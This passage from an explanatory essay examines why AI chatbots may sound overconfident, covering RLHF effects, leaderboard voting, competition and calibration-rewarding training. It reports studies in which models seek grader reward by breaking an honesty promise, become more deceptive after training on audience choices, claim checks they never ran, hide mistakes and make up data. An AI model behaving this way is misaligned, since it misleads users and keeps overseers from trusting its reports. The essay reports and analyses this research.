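Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies coding tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

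A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the later version was far more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. It also followed the grader's preferences more often on harmless matters of coding style, although the size of that trend varied between tests.

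The results concern an automated grader and versions of o3 that had no safety training. The researchers did not measure expressed confidence, so the results are only indirect evidence about it. A model that has learned to do what its grader rewards might drop hedges wherever it predicts that a grader would penalize them, including on kinds of questions that were not in its training. It might also hedge more carefully in calibration tests than elsewhere, which would make those tests less informative.

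### Are current models still overconfident?

Reward models still give hedged answers lower scores, as the 2024 evidence showed. But models' stated confidence no longer generally clusters near the top of the scale. Some recent models are well calibrated or even underconfident, while others remain badly overconfident. The 2026 tests described below don't compare finished models with their pre-RLHF versions, so they can't show how much of any overconfidence comes from training on human approval.

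Small models still tend to be overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 larger models released in 2024 and 2025. One of the researchers was Don Moore, who had run the weight-guessing market with Radzevick. Besides answering standard question sets, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, then stated the chance that the guess was correct to within a certain number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probabilities.

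| Test | Models | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All question sets | All 11 | 88% | 79% |
| Age at death, within 1 year | All 11 | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Age at death, within 20 years | All 11 | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| Age at death, all versions | 6 chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% |
| Age at death, all versions | 5 reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% |

The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people often are. A preference for confidence that raised every confidence estimate would not produce underconfidence on the easy questions. Michael and colleagues mention RLHF only as a possible cause of the models' overall overconfidence.

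Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were almost perfectly calibrated on average in the age task. Their stated confidence also correlated much more strongly with the true probability, averaging 0.94 compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Developers commonly use RLHF on both kinds of commercial model, so RLHF doesn't make overconfidence inevitable.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found even larger differences among 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 four-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence, was somewhat underconfident on every type of question, and had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question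 scored 0.105. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about twice as bad as guessing at random and always saying 25%. Nearly all its ratings were either close to 25% or above 80%. It was one of Google's newest models in the test, yet it did worse than the company's older ones.

In all these tests, researchers asked for a number, which most users never do. A model that gives sensible probabilities on request may still omit them from ordinary answers. In a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review, described by Ulmer and colleagues, chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its answers and never declined to give one.

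How a model expresses uncertainty also depends on the situation. Ulmer and colleagues had six commercial models answer the same trivia questions in different roles. The models almost always expressed some uncertainty when playing a citizen addressing a monarch, but most did so less often in a neutral setting. How well their confidence matched their accuracy also varied widely between roles. Some of this variation may come from imitation, because before any rater sees an answer, models learn from newspapers, books and online comments, which express certainty differently.

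Even a very capable model can be far too confident about problems at the edge of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average estimate of its chance of settling each one was 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%). Its Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering 50% every time.

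Its estimates were still useful for choosing which problems to try. It solved 5% of the conjectures it rated between 50% and 59%, and 38% (three of eight) of those it rated between 80% and 89%. A mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with the highest-rated conjectures, without taking the percentages literally.

The researchers' selection method probably made the model look more overconfident than it would on problems chosen by someone else. The list contained only conjectures that the model rated at 50% or more, so it would tend to include those whose difficulty the model had underestimated and leave out those it had overestimated. The researchers also asked for exactly 100 such problems, so the model had to rate 100 problems at 50% or more, whether or not that many were within its reach.

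## Do rival AI developers face the same pressure, and what offsets it?

Training on human preferences could make a chatbot sound too certain even if its developer had no rivals. Competition adds to this effect only if sounding sure also wins customers or prestige. Clearly testing this would require comparing developers with and without competitors, as Radzevick and Moore did with advisors, but every large AI developer has competitors. The available evidence comes from settings where models compete, and most of it doesn't measure confidence.

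### Where a confident model could win

The shopkeeper could try two chatbots and keep the one that sounds better informed. He would have a better chance of catching exaggeration than he has with a consultant, because asking ten checkable questions a day would give him a record of 25 answers by the third day. But people often ask chatbots things they can't easily check.

There is little evidence on why users switch assistants. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, early testers complained about unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks that ended too soon, despite impressive benchmark results. Users notice these faults because the work doesn't get done, but they are much more likely to miss a wrong date in a fluent paragraph.

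Public leaderboards give developers another reason to please people. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking, so a small preference can decide which model places higher. If two models are equally accurate but 55% of voters prefer the one that leaves out its hedges, that model will almost certainly be ahead after 2,000 votes.

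Surge AI, a data-labeling company, describes a voter who chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. If the pans are equally deep, the rectangular one holds about 84% more. Surge AI says the wrong answer won because it looked more confident, but one vote isn't enough to tell whether confidence, length or layout made the difference.

The evidence on polish is better. In LMArena's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the operators added style to the statistical model behind the ranking. The adjusted model can be written as

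chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + s·d)),

where a and b are the two models' strengths, d is the difference in some feature of style, such as length, and s is how much that feature attracts votes. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which corresponds to a total of about 0.41 inside the brackets. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that, A would win only about 53% of the votes with answers of equal length.

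LMArena controlled for length and for the number of headers, lists and bold passages. With these controls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard questions and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third, according to LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues at LMArena later added a control for emotional tone after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive. Scale AI's rival leaderboard adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

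None of these controls counts hedges or stated probabilities. The operators could easily add hedges to the formula, but that would only stop the ranking from penalizing them. To reward a model for hedging its wrong answers more often than its right ones, the operators would need to know which answers were right. Controlling for length has a similar problem, since a longer answer may win by containing more useful information.

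Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" can also rank a model that guesses above a more cautious rival. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The cautious model says "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while its rival guesses and gets eight of them right. The rival scores 68 to the cautious model's 60, even though it gave 32 wrong answers and the cautious model gave none. A developer that teaches its model to abstain can look worse than its rivals on most of the popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined.

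### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models to win over an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

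The researchers then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what audience members thought of each version. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked for falsehoods and other harms in messages written before and after training. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Messages with falsehoods before training | After training |
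|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The largest increase was for Qwen on social media, where falsehoods almost tripled. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model wrote 80 in its post. In the sales task, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

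The sales results are weak. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, the increases amount to three or four extra misleading pitches, which could easily be due to chance. El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods.

Win rates and falsehoods also didn't always rise together. Llama's social media posts won more often after training but contained fewer falsehoods. Under the simpler training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its win rate was 50.1%, practically a tie.

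When El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, the people also preferred those from the Llama model trained with text feedback, choosing them in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Most of that advantage must have come from something other than misrepresentation, such as livelier writing. If 2.6% of the trained model's descriptions were misleading and people chose every one of those, this would add only about 1.3 percentage points to an even split.

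The study measured how often messages contained falsehoods. A model that invents a silicone case does state something it has no basis for, but the checks didn't record how sure each message sounded or compare stated certainty with accuracy. The experiment also lacked a group trained on the same audience's ratings of single messages instead of its choices between two. It therefore shows that training on an audience's choices can increase falsehood, but not how much of that effect comes from competition.

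### Rewarding calibration during training

Developers can offset this pressure by changing what training rewards. Leng and colleagues found that reward models give higher rewards to high confidence scores, and proposed two changes to PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF. PPO-M adds confidence scores to the reward model's training examples so that the model can learn to favor high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. PPO-C adjusts each reward according to how it compares with a running average of past rewards.

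A simple version of the second method would add this amount to each reward:

(reward − average) × (stated confidence − 0.5).

An answer that scores one point above average would then gain 0.4 if the model stated 90% confidence and lose 0.3 if it stated 20%. An answer one point below average would lose 0.4 at 90% confidence and gain 0.3 at 20%. Both of Leng and colleagues' methods reduced calibration error while keeping performance comparable to that of ordinary PPO.

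In the simple version, a convincing error can still earn a bonus for high confidence if the reward model scores it as a good answer. The simple version also isn't a proper scoring rule, because a model whose expected score is above average would earn the most by stating 100% confidence, even if it had a 30% chance of being wrong.

When the correct answer is known, developers can use a proper scoring rule instead. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give both an answer and its confidence q, then rewarded it with

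c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)².

The first part grows with p, the chance that the answer is right, and the second part is zero only when the stated confidence equals p. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. If that answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 70% confidence and 0.43 for stating 95%. Ordinary right-or-wrong training would give an expected reward of 0.70 in both cases.

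Some proper scoring rules would reward deliberately wrong answers here. If Damani and colleagues had used a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would expect a reward of −0.19 for an honest attempt, but could get zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Being deliberately wrong would score better whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Under the Brier penalty, an honest attempt with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p², which is never below zero.

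They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, using 20,000 questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs, so low confidence was often justified. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. The last two columns are averages over six kinds of questions the model had not trained on.

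| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other questions | Calibration error on other questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

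The penalty barely reduced accuracy. The model could have achieved a small calibration error by stating 62% every time, but it also tended to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, no better than chance, after right-or-wrong training.

Changing the reward reduced calibration error much more than asking for careful thought did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 9 points even without that step.

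Good calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. The 21-point error is less than half what right-or-wrong training produced, but it is about as large as the exaggerations advisors in this field are criticized for. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar gap for a related model trained on the Brier score alone, whose error was about 16 points on the kinds of trivia it had trained on and 33 points on school mathematics. Researchers are still refining the approach. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model states while still reasoning.

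The method needs questions whose answers a computer can check, which excludes much of what people ask chatbots. It also trains only the confidence number a model gives when asked, not the wording of its ordinary answers. And if a developer later trained the model on human preferences, the reward model could push it to sound more confident again.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, includes a test that doesn't reward blind guessing. The test, AA-Omniscience, consists of factual questions on 41 topics, which the model answers without web access. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and an abstention scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model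 is more than 50% likely to be right.

Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5, though the difference was within the margin of error. It abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A net score can stay the same despite such a change. For example, if each wrong answer subtracts one point, a model with 60 right answers, three wrong ones and 37 abstentions scores 57 out of 100, as does one with 78 right, 21 wrong and one abstention. If each wrong answer subtracted nine points, the first would score 33 and the second −111. Users who need to avoid mistakes should look at the number of wrong answers separately.

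The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it had identified as false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when its system prompt called for it. The system prompt holds standing instructions from the business deploying the model. A company selling advice could therefore instruct the model to sound more certain than it otherwise would, and that overstatement would not come from poor calibration.

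*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding from a biology exercise that the next version, Mythos 5.2, was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The model tended to overrate the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. The card's section on hallucinations doesn't report how often the model abstained or whether its confidence matched its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, lists only the same test under that heading.

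Users can flag only the errors they notice, so this test probably misses many of the confident mistakes that persuade people. It may also favor newer models, because a collection of one model's mistakes will make that model look bad next to almost any other. If some of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison exaggerates Astra's improvement.

OpenAI's tests of how models report their own work are closer to a test of unwarranted certainty. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims, such as reporting checks it hadn't run, about four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so about ten times as often as Astra. But the problem persists. OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to Constantin (2026) in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model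 incidents*.

### How the pressure differs from the human case

Clients choose a consultant directly, but a chatbot goes through several rounds of selection. Paid raters and reward models score its answers, the developer decides which version to release, and users decide which product to keep. The raters may never use the chatbot themselves, so how it answers can reflect their preferences more than its users'. Users can switch to another chatbot, but raters with similar tastes may have shaped that one too.

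Selection also works faster on models than on people. A consultant may need years to learn that clients like certainty, and a company needs several promotions to fill its upper ranks with overconfident managers. El and Zou changed their models' behavior with a single pass through about a thousand examples per task. Keverenge notes that OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had followed it with several newer models by mid-November. Each release can quickly spread a change in tone, or a correction, to everyone who uses the product.

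The shopkeeper can't do much to change what consultants are paid for, because pay for accuracy large enough to offset the lure of his fee would cost more than the fee itself. A developer can change the training reward, as Damani and colleagues did by adding one term, and a leaderboard's operators can change how they count votes. But neither can decide what customers like, and if customers prefer unwarranted certainty, a developer that trains its model to be calibrated may lose some of them to rivals that don't. The loss might be small, since Gaertig and Simmons found that people accept advice that comes with a probability. However, they tested human advisors and statistical forecasts, not competing chatbots.
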